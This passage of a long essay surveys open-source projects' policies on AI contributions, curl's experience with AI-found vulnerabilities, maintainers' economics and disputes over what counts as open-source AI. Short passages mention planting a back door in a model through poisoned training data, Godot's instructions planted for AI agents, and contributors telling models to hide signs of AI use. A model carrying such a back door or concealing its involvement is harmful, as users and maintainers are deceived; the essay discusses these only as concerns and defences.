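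Proposal A's supporters conceded that individual AI sessions do not use massive resources, but objected that the sessions are possible only because companies scraped the web without regard for licenses or robots.txt. Crawlers had also harmed Debian itself by making parts of its infrastructure unreachable. This argument resembles the case for a boycott, in which a buyer refuses a product because of how the seller made it, even if one purchase changes nothing.

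A boycott by about a thousand Debian developers would hardly affect an AI company's income or the climate. Proposal H's supporters anticipated this objection and replied that other people's failure to stop is more reason to act. That is a coherent moral position, but it doesn't show that a ban would reduce emissions. A ban on all AI output also treats a contributor who runs an open-weight model on her own computer the same as one who pays a company whose crawlers overloaded Debian. The companies' conduct is a reason to distinguish between them, but few of the bans do so.

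Other developers worry about power and skill. The developers of PieFed, a discussion platform, fear that programmers will lose their abilities and that devalued labor will concentrate power among billionaires. Defenders of AI answer that it helps volunteers with little spare time, a point emphasized in the winning Debian text. Both could be true, since the same tool might help a developer volunteer and also put her out of paid work, but a project's ban can influence only the volunteering.

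Dependence on proprietary tools is easier for a project to prevent. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* forbids any process that needs a language model and requires documentation to be written primarily for humans. The policy is meant to keep Rust from becoming "pay-to-play". It protects contributors who avoid AI without stopping others from using it.

Rust's developers largely kept ethical objections, which rarely end in agreement, out of their debate over an LLM policy. In *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, DeVault (2026) quotes the rules for comments on the proposal, which barred discussion of AI's long-term social effects, its environmental impact, the copyright status of its output and moral judgements about its users. Excluding these subjects probably made a decision possible. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) explains that Rust works by consensus and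 had no consensus for either a complete ban or unrestricted use. Five teams adopted the resulting policy.

### Servo's reversal

In 2025, Servo's steering committee voted for two proposals to relax the project's ban by allowing some AI use, including experiments with Copilot, and asked for the community's views only afterwards. *Generative AI in Servo* (Azabani, 2025), a committee member's account, describes the response as overwhelmingly negative. The committee dropped the proposals, and the ban was still in Servo's rules in October 2026, according to Open Source Says No.

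Azabani's account cites eleven responses from people who said they would stop donating and one from a contributor who said they would stop contributing. They may not have followed through, and people with strong objections are more likely to comment. Still, Servo depends partly on donations, and ethical objections can reduce a project's income even if they do not change how AI companies behave. Some commenters also argued that a project's rejection of AI is credible only if it refuses AI contributions.

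### Access for people with disabilities or limited English

A ban can exclude people who need AI to take part. According to the Ubuntu Server Gazette, Ubuntu Server's documentation team refused to adopt one because AI is an "incredible accessibility tool" for many people. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a commenter asked whether Rust's rules covered speech-to-text software that uses a language model to correct misheard words, and said it would be highly problematic if they did.

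Azabani, who defends Servo's ban and is hard of hearing, would allow speech input because the speaker still decides what to write. Azabani also suggests allowing machine translation in discussions but not in code or documentation. Godot's developers accept machine translation if a person wrote the original.

Zig's developers forbid contributors from using AI even for translation. They tell contributors to write in their own language and let readers choose a translation tool. This is reasonably fair, because readers can check the original when a translation is unclear. But it does little for someone with a hand injury who uses a model to avoid typing. Exceptions for speech input and translation address most of the objection that a ban limits access, but they don't help people who depend on a model to write the code itself.

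### What different bans cover

Zig's developers forbid contributors from using AI to write or edit anything they submit, or to find bugs. The developers of stb, a collection of small C libraries, go further in one respect and refuse even bug reports that an AI has only analysed. Servo's ban covers only AI output, so contributors may ask a model about the code and then write their own patches, although the developers warn that the answers are often wrong.

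Many projects restrict AI only in communication. The developers of Vector, a program for collecting system data, encourage contributors to use AI for code but tell them to "keep conversations human". Others bar only autonomous agents, or only AI-generated material from outsiders, as Meilisearch does. Distributions such as Gentoo exempt the outside programs they package, because they cannot set rules for thousands of other projects. GCC's *AI Policy* similarly exempts code that the compiler's developers import.

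GCC's developers decline "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from model output. According to It's FOSS, the threshold is around 15 lines, and several small changes from one person can add up to it. Rust's developers allow larger generated changes as an experiment, under much stricter conditions than other code.

| What a contributor does with a model | Zig | Servo | GCC | Rust |
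|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a bug, checks it and reports it in her own words | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she discloses it |
| Translates her comment into English | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden | Allowed if she checks it | Allowed if she discloses it |
| Submits a generated ten-line fix | Forbidden | Forbidden | Maintainers may accept it if she marks it | She needs a reviewer's agreement first, unless it is trivial |
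| Submits 200 lines of generated tests | Forbidden | Forbidden | Maintainers may accept them if she marks them | She needs a reviewer's agreement first |
| Submits a generated 200-line feature | Forbidden | Forbidden | Declined | She needs a reviewer's agreement first |

Under Rust's experiment, a generated change must also be well tested, fully understood by both author and reviewer, and very unlikely to break the compiler's safety guarantees. Members of the Rust organisation may depart from the last condition, though the policy strongly discourages it. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period are generated, the teams stop merging generated ones until the share falls below half, and for at least ten days. This limit does more to protect contributors who avoid AI than a rule about individual patches would, because a project can come to depend on AI even if every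 patch is good.

These policies have different reasons behind them, so different events could end them. GCC's developers will review theirs by the start of 2027, and a clear court ruling on copyright could remove much of the reason for it. Such a ruling would not affect Cro's argument for betting on people.

### Can maintainers detect AI?

Detection software is a poor way to enforce any of these rules. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on human code and on code from seven generators. Two of the dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-generated, giving them 50% accuracy, no better than chance. The general-purpose models did better, but their reliability varied with the generator and the prompt. A project might have to replace even a carefully chosen detector whenever contributors changed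 models.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) tests an AI-code detector on code that people wrote before AI assistance became widespread. The detector wrongly flagged about 17% of single lines and 9 to 10% of short blocks, but a much smaller share of whole files. At the single-line rate, it would flag about six lines of a 37-line patch written without AI. Patches usually change only a few lines of a file, so maintainers would mostly need the detector for short pieces of code, where it is least accurate.

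Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, relies on experience instead. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he admits his team surely missed some AI-assisted patches, but says models make different mistakes from people and heavy users of coding agents have a "digital smell". He may well recognise careless submissions, but he has no way to count the AI-assisted ones he missed.

Cro thinks critics who say nobody can detect AI have missed the point of the policy. A developer who works with a contributor over several patches learns whether she understands her code, however she wrote it. That is a good defence of how Zig's developers choose people, but it also suggests that they could judge contributors by their understanding without a ban, as LLVM's developers do. The ban may still discourage some people before anyone spends time on them.

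### A statement of intent

Proposal D's supporters in Debian called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable". Proposal A's supporters replied that their proposal was a statement of intent and that they trusted Debian's members to follow it in good faith. Debian has an established membership and ways to discipline members, so this trust is more reasonable there than in a project where anyone with a GitHub account can send a patch.

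Rust's developers knew that many clauses in their AI policy were unenforceable but included them to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor must either follow the policy or knowingly break it. Lying about AI use violates the code of conduct. It brings a warning first, and repeat offenders may be banned. Nelson adds that a clear rule lets moderators act on what someone did without having to prove intent. Sign-offs under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) similarly rely on trust.

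The evidence on compliance is mostly discouraging. Zig's developers caught people who had denied using AI. Godot's guidelines already prohibited contributions made entirely by AI when *Add self-disclosure for AI bots* (StarryWorm, 2026) reported that such pull requests were increasing. In April, the project adopted its proposal to plant instructions that prompt AI agents to identify themselves. This can catch only agents that read and follow the instructions.

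Maintainers can also unintentionally discourage honesty about AI use. Outlook Respawn reports that Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's leaders, said that when a contributor discloses using AI for a contribution, reviewers "mechanically trust it less." Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* describes people who instruct their models to hide signs of AI use.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a ban changes the number or quality of contributions. Hora and colleagues published their collection of policies partly so that other researchers could study such effects. A simple comparison of projects with and without bans would be misleading, because maintainers who already receive many bad submissions have more reason to adopt a ban. Researchers would need to follow the same projects before and after a ban, alongside similar projects that didn't change their rules.

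### Honest contributors under suspicion

A ban gives reviewers a reason to look for signs of AI, and some will accuse the wrong person. Rust's policy warns that "style is not evidence" and says that people who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who over-explain are the most likely to be falsely accused. It asks reviewers who doubt an author's denial to report the case privately to moderators. Zig's developers also forbid public accusations, whereas Ghostty's publish their list of denounced users.

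Codeberg reports that people who had put real effort into analysing a problem were accused of using AI, but doesn't say how many. Counting those who deny the accusation would be a poor measure of false accusations, since some may be lying and some innocent newcomers probably leave without arguing.

Suspicion also takes up maintainers' time. A Godot maintainer quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026) described second-guessing every newcomer's pull request several times a day. Wrong code might come from a model or from an honest beginner, and the maintainer couldn't be sure which even when the newcomer denied using AI. The maintainer's proposed solution was money to pay more reviewers.

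### Moves between hosting sites

Developers who dislike a project's or hosting site's approach to AI can leave. Zig's developers left GitHub in November 2025, mainly because its automation service was unreliable. In *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025), Kelley described fewer breaches of Zig's AI ban as a "bonus" of leaving, and blamed GitHub for pressing users to write reports with Copilot. The move put at risk Zig's donations through GitHub Sponsors, a large part of its income.

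Other departures had similarly mixed causes. The blogger Robert reports that Ghostty's founder announced a move in April 2026 mainly for reliability, while Gentoo's developers cited repeated prompts to use Copilot when they began moving their mirrors and contributions to Codeberg. Keenable's *Most documented repo moves flee GitHub* found 33 documented moves between hosting sites in the year to August 2026, 13 of them to Codeberg. The count comes from an automated web search that would miss unannounced moves, and it includes moves made for any reason. It suggests that a few well-known projects have left GitHub, with no sign of a mass departure over AI.

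In July 2026, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those that consist mostly of AI-generated code. About half of the active members voted. Codeberg's administrators complained that some projects with one developer and almost no users used as much computing time and storage as its largest communities. They also blamed demand from AI companies for higher hardware prices, including a rise from €700 to €3,700 for one type of drive.

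Codeberg's moderators do not plan to scan for generated code or delete projects in bulk. They are unlikely to act against a project with an active community or a long history before AI, and will probably tolerate small experiments. This makes the rule workable but leaves developers unsure whether their projects are allowed. In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher wrote that he could no longer say what percentage of his recent projects he had written himself. He expects moderate developers to leave and suggests that a stricter rule might be better because it would at least be clear.

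### Forks and lost contributions

Developers who disagree with a project about AI can also fork it, which means continuing work on a separate copy of the code. At GZDoom, developers who opposed the leader's use of AI left and did this. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that was written in Zig, kept an AI-assisted change in their own fork of Zig, which made it compile Bun four times as fast. They said that because of Zig's ban, they did not plan to offer the change to the project, according to Willison (2026).

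A core Zig contributor explained that the team would have refused the patch even without the ban, because the way it split up the compiler's work had consequences for the language itself. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that bans deprive projects of valuable work. By mid-May, Bun's developers were moving from Zig to Rust. The ban may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show it, and Rust's own rules on generated code aren't permissive either.

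## What maintainers gain and lose from AI tools

Some open-source developers endorse AI tools mainly because of gains like Bun's faster compiler. Maintainers have to weigh these gains against the work that other people create for them by using AI tools, and some maintainers have also lost income.

### Time saved on a task

The first careful trial of AI tools found that they slowed developers down. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 with sixteen experienced developers working on mature open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by about a quarter, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by a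 fifth. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them therefore deserve little weight.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI saves him 18 hours out of 65, or 28%, but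 if he holds back the tenth task, the trial measures no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem because no one had to work without AI. Participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group did in eight. This was a pilot with one task, which wasn't open-source maintenance, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI. But if a newer model can nearly halve the time, a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

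### More code than releases

Faster coding does not lead to an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

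| What the developers produced | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers matched developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity, but this does not fully rule out that people adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. They attribute the shrinking effect to the need for a person to review and release the code, since more code is a poor substitute for that person's time. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If code and human effort count equally in a single production step, then at that value doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

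Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same obstacle at 718 companies. After the companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The obstacle is probably greater for volunteer projects, which usually can't assign staff to review as companies can.

### Maintainers who changed their minds

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who co-founded the GNOME desktop and maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of SwiftTerm hid symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year such fixes have mostly become roughly right. Open-source developers used to answer complaints with "patches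 welcome", knowing that few people would learn an unfamiliar codebase to send one. Now people do send patches, and de Icaza values each one as evidence that a real user hit a real problem.

SwiftTerm's maintainer saves reviewing time by running Claude and ChatGPT over each patch before he reads it. They find design flaws that would take him hours to trace, and he pays for them himself because many casual contributors can't afford the best models. In terms of the break-even rule for reviews, he has reduced the time each review takes, while better models have raised the share of good patches. But SwiftTerm is fairly small, and he admits that a few overstretched maintainers would struggle to do the same on a larger project.

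De Icaza also offered Godot a small, tested bug fix and disclosed his use of AI, and the project rejected it under its policy. His team keeps 60 to 80 more improvements in its own copy of Godot, which AI has made easy to maintain. He would benefit from looser rules, but this is an example of a loss that Godot's maintainers cannot easily see.

Linus Torvalds has also warmed to AI tools. In 2024 he described AI as 90% marketing and 10% reality, but by January 2026 he had let Google's coding agent Antigravity write part of a hobby audio project in Python, a language he said he knew little about. That project carried little risk, but his sarcastic remarks in October about AI bans concerned the kernel.

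### Curl and the false reports

The gains and losses are clearest in security reports, and the best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. He has worked on it full-time since 2019.

In April 2019 the project began to pay people who found security flaws, through the reporting site HackerOne. This bug bounty paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent reports that a chatbot had invented. Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives the example of a report that described a flaw in a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugging session as proof.

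Stenberg first added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. According to LWN, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them in public, which helped a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Money was probably only part of the cause, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at Ruby, Node or Rails, which also paid for reports.

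According to jantangring's *AI slop?*, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI-based scanners to find 50 real bugs in curl in 2025. The security company AISLE, whose own system found real flaws in curl, argues that AI made the typical report worse and the best reports better. AISLE is advertising its product, but its argument fits what happened at curl.

### When the reports became real

The false reports had nearly stopped by spring. In May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. With twice as many reports and at least three times the confirmed share, there were roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but it cannot explain why more good reports then arrived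 without a reward. Better models are a more likely explanation.

When one AI tool found no flaws in curl, that turned out to be weak evidence that none remained. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing on its list. Within days, AISLE's system discovered six vulnerabilities, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project brought forward its October release, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities, because one of them was serious.

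People who oppose AI often tell Stenberg to ignore vulnerability reports made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he answers that a vulnerability endangers users however someone found it, and that every report of the past few months had involved AI. These reports are a hard case for a complete ban on AI. A project can refuse a generated patch and write its own, but if it refuses to read a correct report, the flaw stays in the program, where an attacker with a similar model may find it.

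Assessing a report takes hours or days, and the better ones take longer. In one week of October, the curl project received about ten a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting release (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Two days later it began to handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that anyone could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he calls this a survival measure for maintainers who were close to their limit. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before a fix exists, but over 90% of recent submissions were minor enough to be handled this way.

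### Who fixes the flaws

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers made of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described

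Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, though few to a security problem. Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the problem from an overlong report and write the fix. About two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, and that he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

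Other projects have seen the same change. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git and Django, among others, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were receiving many good AI-assisted reports. Mozilla announced in April that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Mozilla has paid engineers, and few open-source projects could fix that many at once. Anthropic disclosed the same month that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found across all kinds of software were still unpatched. Many of those reports were only weeks old, so the share must have fallen since, but Mythos was finding vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers were fixing them.

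### What AI companies give

AI companies have responded with model access, money and scanning. The largest programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave selected companies and open-source organisations early use of Mythos. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, of which $2.5 million went to two Linux Foundation security initiatives and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. A month earlier, a group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had given the same two initiatives $12.5 million. Anthropic also promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years.

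Individual maintainers of popular projects could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for six free months of a subscription that normally costs $200 a month.

Glasswing's credits are worth 25 times its donations, and they can be spent only on Anthropic's service. They can pay for finding many more flaws but not for a maintainer's time to check them, which curl lacks. Stenberg asks companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers.

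The cash is also small compared with what open source already receives. A 2024 survey that Koren and other economists cite in their study of AI's effect on open source estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' working time. The $12.5 million grant is about 0.16% of that. But the comparison understates the grant's usefulness, because a grant to a foundation can pay for security work that no single employer has a reason to fund.

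Critics worry more about dependence than about the amount of money involved. When a free AI subscription runs out, a maintainer who has organised her reviews around it has to start paying whatever the company charges or go back to slower methods. Rust's developers had this danger in mind when they ruled out any process that needs a language model.

AI companies have also bought the makers of open-source tools. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Astral, whose uv and Ruff are widely used to install and check Python code. The buyers promised to keep the tools open source. If they broke that promise, the permissive licenses would let anyone continue from the existing code, though there is no guarantee that anyone would. The people who know the code best now work for the AI company, which can direct their work and may favour features that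 suit its own agents.

### Lost visits and lost income

Many small projects earn money because people visit them. A programmer who reads a date library's documentation may notice that its author offers paid support, or may report a mistake. If an agent reads the documentation for her, she may never learn that the library exists.

Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, is the standard example of what maintainers can lose from AI tools. The company behind it gives the toolkit away and sells ready-made page designs, which customers mostly found through the documentation. In January 2026, just after laying off most of his engineers, its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever used Tailwind.

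Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of this effect. "Vibe coding" here means letting an agent choose and combine packages. In the model, a developer pays to build a program and learns how good it is only afterwards. She publishes it if the reward from its users will cover the cost of packaging and maintaining it. Agents then change two things:

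- **Lower costs.** New software builds on existing packages, which agents make easier to use. If 70% of use goes through agents, this cuts the cost of development by about 12%.
- **Lower rewards.** Only people who use a package directly bring its author any reward, such as income or reputation. At the same 70%, the reward per user falls by 70%.

The second effect is far larger, so fewer developers start projects and fewer publish them. With the values that Koren and colleagues chose for their parameters, the formulas give these changes once agents handle 70% of use:

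| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Projects started | −74% |
| Packages published | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | −5% |
| Benefit to users | −36% |

Users lose overall because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though each remaining package is easier to use. For as many projects to start as before, the reward per user could fall by no more than 11%. Either agent users would have to bring in 84% as much as direct users, or 84% of the income would have to come from sources unrelated to use, such as grants.

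Koren and colleagues say the collapse depends on their assumption about income. They also had no estimate of how readily people switch between open-source packages, so they borrowed a figure from a study of video games.

The essay *fueling open source with vibes and money* objects that vibe coding kills open source only if open source means businesses like Tailwind. Many people write open-source code because they need it themselves or because an employer pays them, and they lose nothing when people use their code through an agent. Most of the $7.7 billion estimate is employees' time, which supports this objection. The model is more convincing for a package that one person or a small company maintains to attract customers.

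The number of packages also shows no collapse so far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that growth in new packages rose to 23% on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and to 123% on crates.io, its Rust equivalent, after coding agents appeared in February 2025. The study can't establish that agents caused this, and some of the new packages may be spam. Trouble could still come later, since maintaining a package for years takes much more work than publishing it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the big app stores but no rise in total use.

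If both of Wathan's figures start from the same date, the drop in documentation visits explains only part of Tailwind's lost revenue. Visits fell to 60% of their former level, but revenue fell to 20%, so Tailwind now earns about a third as much per visit. A likely reason is that a model can now produce a decent page design on request, which would have hurt Tailwind's sales even if everyone still read the documentation. After Wathan's announcement, several companies, including Google's AI division, signed up as sponsors. That helped Tailwind, but a less famous project could not count on the same response.

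The maintainers of curl and SwiftTerm hear from more people than before, through vulnerability reports and patches, which also suggests that agents do not simply cut maintainers off from users. Agents do reduce the contact that used to lead to sales, and a maintainer may get more work and less money at the same time.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already record which packages they load, so usage would be easy to count. Getting competing companies to agree to pay for code whose licenses let them use it for free would be harder.

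A programmer who blogs as randogoth would rather stop publishing his source code. In *Free, Not Open* (randogoth, 2026), he argues that shared development still works for large programs like Linux, but that lone authors now get little in return for sharing their code. His own license keeps a program free to use but its source closed, and each release becomes open source on the 91st day after he abandons it. He acknowledges that public code lets more people look for flaws, but says a one-person project has only one defender anyway. Curl's maintainers took the opposite approach and made most of their vulnerability reports public, but they have a large community that might help.

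## When a model counts as open source, and what the dispute did to model releases

A program's source code is the text its author wrote, so Randogoth's users know exactly what he withholds. Developers disagree about what counts as the source code of an AI model. The answer affects which models they call open source, which ones Debian could ship, and which AI companies are exempt from some paperwork under EU law.

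### What a model's source might be

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) judges software licenses by its Open Source Definition, which requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. Nobody disputes what that form is for the date library, since a user who wants to change how it treats 29 February edits a text file and rebuilds the library.

Suppose the author adds a small neural network that understands informal dates such as "a week on Tuesday". He collects 100,000 sentences from his customers' emails, labels each with the right date, and writes a program that trains the network on them. He then has the sentences, the training program and the weights, which are the network's trained parameters. Users can run the network with only the weights and a short program.

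If the network reads "03/04" as 3 April when an American means 4 March, a user who has the weights can often fix the problem by fine-tuning them, which means continuing the training with a few hundred corrected examples. But she can't check whether the author mislabelled some of his sentences, or remove those sentences and train again, without the data, the training program and enough computing power to repeat the training. Repeating it for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so even the company that built the model usually starts from the weights when it wants a change.

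Developers can therefore reasonably call the weights a model's preferred form if they mainly want to fine-tune it, but not if they want to audit it or rebuild it differently.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, and the text was still at version 1.0 in July 2026. The definition requires developers to release a system's weights and the complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it. They must also provide enough information about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but they don't have to release the data itself.

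The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

1. Source is whatever people prefer to work from when they modify a system.
2. People who modify models need the training and data-processing code more than the raw data.
3. Developers may lawfully train on some data that they may not pass on, such as medical records.
4. A definition that required all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

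The evidence for the second step is that volunteers in the drafting process ranked the code above the data, which shows little beyond their opinion. The third step is stronger. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, points out that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them.

The OSI's requirements for data depend on what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and redistribute, explain where to find data that is merely public or for sale, and describe data they cannot share in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. However, the duty to share appears only in the OSI's FAQ. The definition itself asks for a list of public data and where to obtain it, so a developer could comply without sharing any data.

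The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the OSI's definition in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He wrote that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", so a definition that allows secret data and secret mechanisms makes no sense. His first point is defensible. The second overstates what the OSI allows, because developers who withhold some data must still describe all of it and publish all the training code.

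Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) objected mainly that the public cannot repeat the training. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024), he blamed this on the OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. He noted that the original Open Source Definition came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free software, whereas the OSI had only a few generative systems to look at in 2024. He was unsure whether every training set must be under a free license, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to reissue its text as recommendations.

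Kühn and Richard Fontana, whose comment helped settle the chardet dispute, ran for the OSI's board as reformers in early 2025. The OSI excluded both from the results in a dispute over the agreement that board members must sign.

### Debian's proposal of 2025

Debian has its own standard, the Debian Free Software Guidelines, from which the OSI derived its definition of open-source software. Only software that meets the guidelines may enter "main", the part of Debian's archive that counts as the operating system itself. Software that fails them can go into a separate section called "non-free".

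In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed an interpretation of how the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) apply to AI models. *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) concerned models under a free license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, whose developers had withheld the training data or the training program. Zhou's Proposal A would have kept these models out of the main section of Debian's archive, but took no position on the non-free section. Zhou accepted that such a model might satisfy the OSI.

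In an appendix to the proposal, Zhou conceded that almost no useful model could enter main, and that volunteers, who once wrote free programs on their own, could not afford to train large models. But users could still download models elsewhere, and Debian would not have to distribute packages of ten gigabytes or more.

Russ Allbery, who seconded three of the texts in the 2026 vote on contributions, made the fullest case for requiring the data. He argued that source code is also meant to let people see how a program came to be, which weights can't show. He also worried about tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door, a hidden response to particular prompts, and a company could make its model praise its own products. Having the data would make it possible, though not easy, to find tampering, and users could then rebuild a smaller model without the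 offending data.

His third reason was consent. Allbery thought that training a classifier to recognise cats is probably a fair use of other people's cat photographs, but that the classifier can't be free software unless the photographers agree, because nobody may otherwise redistribute the photographs as source. He considered language models worse, since companies build them to produce work that competes with the authors' own work.

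Sam Hartman disagreed about what counts as source. In Debian's *Proposal Alternative* (2025), he wrote that, given the cost of training, the model itself is often the preferred form for modification, and that developers who had the original data would often not start from it. His text would have allowed a model if users could modify it in practice, for example by fine-tuning, provided its developers were not privately working from something better. This describes well how people use large language models, but it doesn't resolve Allbery's worry about tampering, because someone who fine-tunes a model may never encounter the prompt that triggers the back door.

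Debian never voted on either text. Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was underprepared. He could not tell which packages the rule would affect, because some programs contain small models. He planned to scan the whole archive for files that looked like arrays of numbers, and to demonstrate a back door in a small network trained on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Hartman withdrew his text the same day, acknowledging in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) that too few people had seconded it. Another proposer also withdrew and hoped to bring the question back after more research. Under Debian's constitution, a resolution lapses when no option has a proposer, and Debian does not appear to have voted on the status of models since.

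### The Free Software Foundation and the Conservancy

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) judges the software, model and training data together, as what it calls a machine learning application. FOSS Force, a free software news site, quotes the FSF as saying that such an application is free only if all the training data, and the scripts that process them, respect users' freedoms. In slides from a 2025 conference talk, the FSF added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as continue its training.

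The FSF makes one concession when developers have good moral reasons, such as patients' privacy, for not releasing data. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the FSF would still call the application nonfree but might excuse its use for a vital job, such as diagnosing disease, if the component software is free and users can retrain the model. The OSI instead changed what counts as source to make room for medical models. The FSF's approach is more consistent because it keeps the standard and relaxes the judgement of people who use such models, but it gives a hospital no open-source label to show a funder.

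The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) has avoided issuing a definition. In 2024 it published an "aspirational" statement, *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom*, and in 2026 it still considered that no system met this standard. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* (June 2026) says developers may use proprietary models as a strategic compromise when these greatly speed up work on free software, and asks people with the right skills to make building freer systems a high priority.

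### The European Commission's reading

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's legal duties depend partly on whether its model counts as open source. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on their models. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties for models under a free and open-source license if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public.

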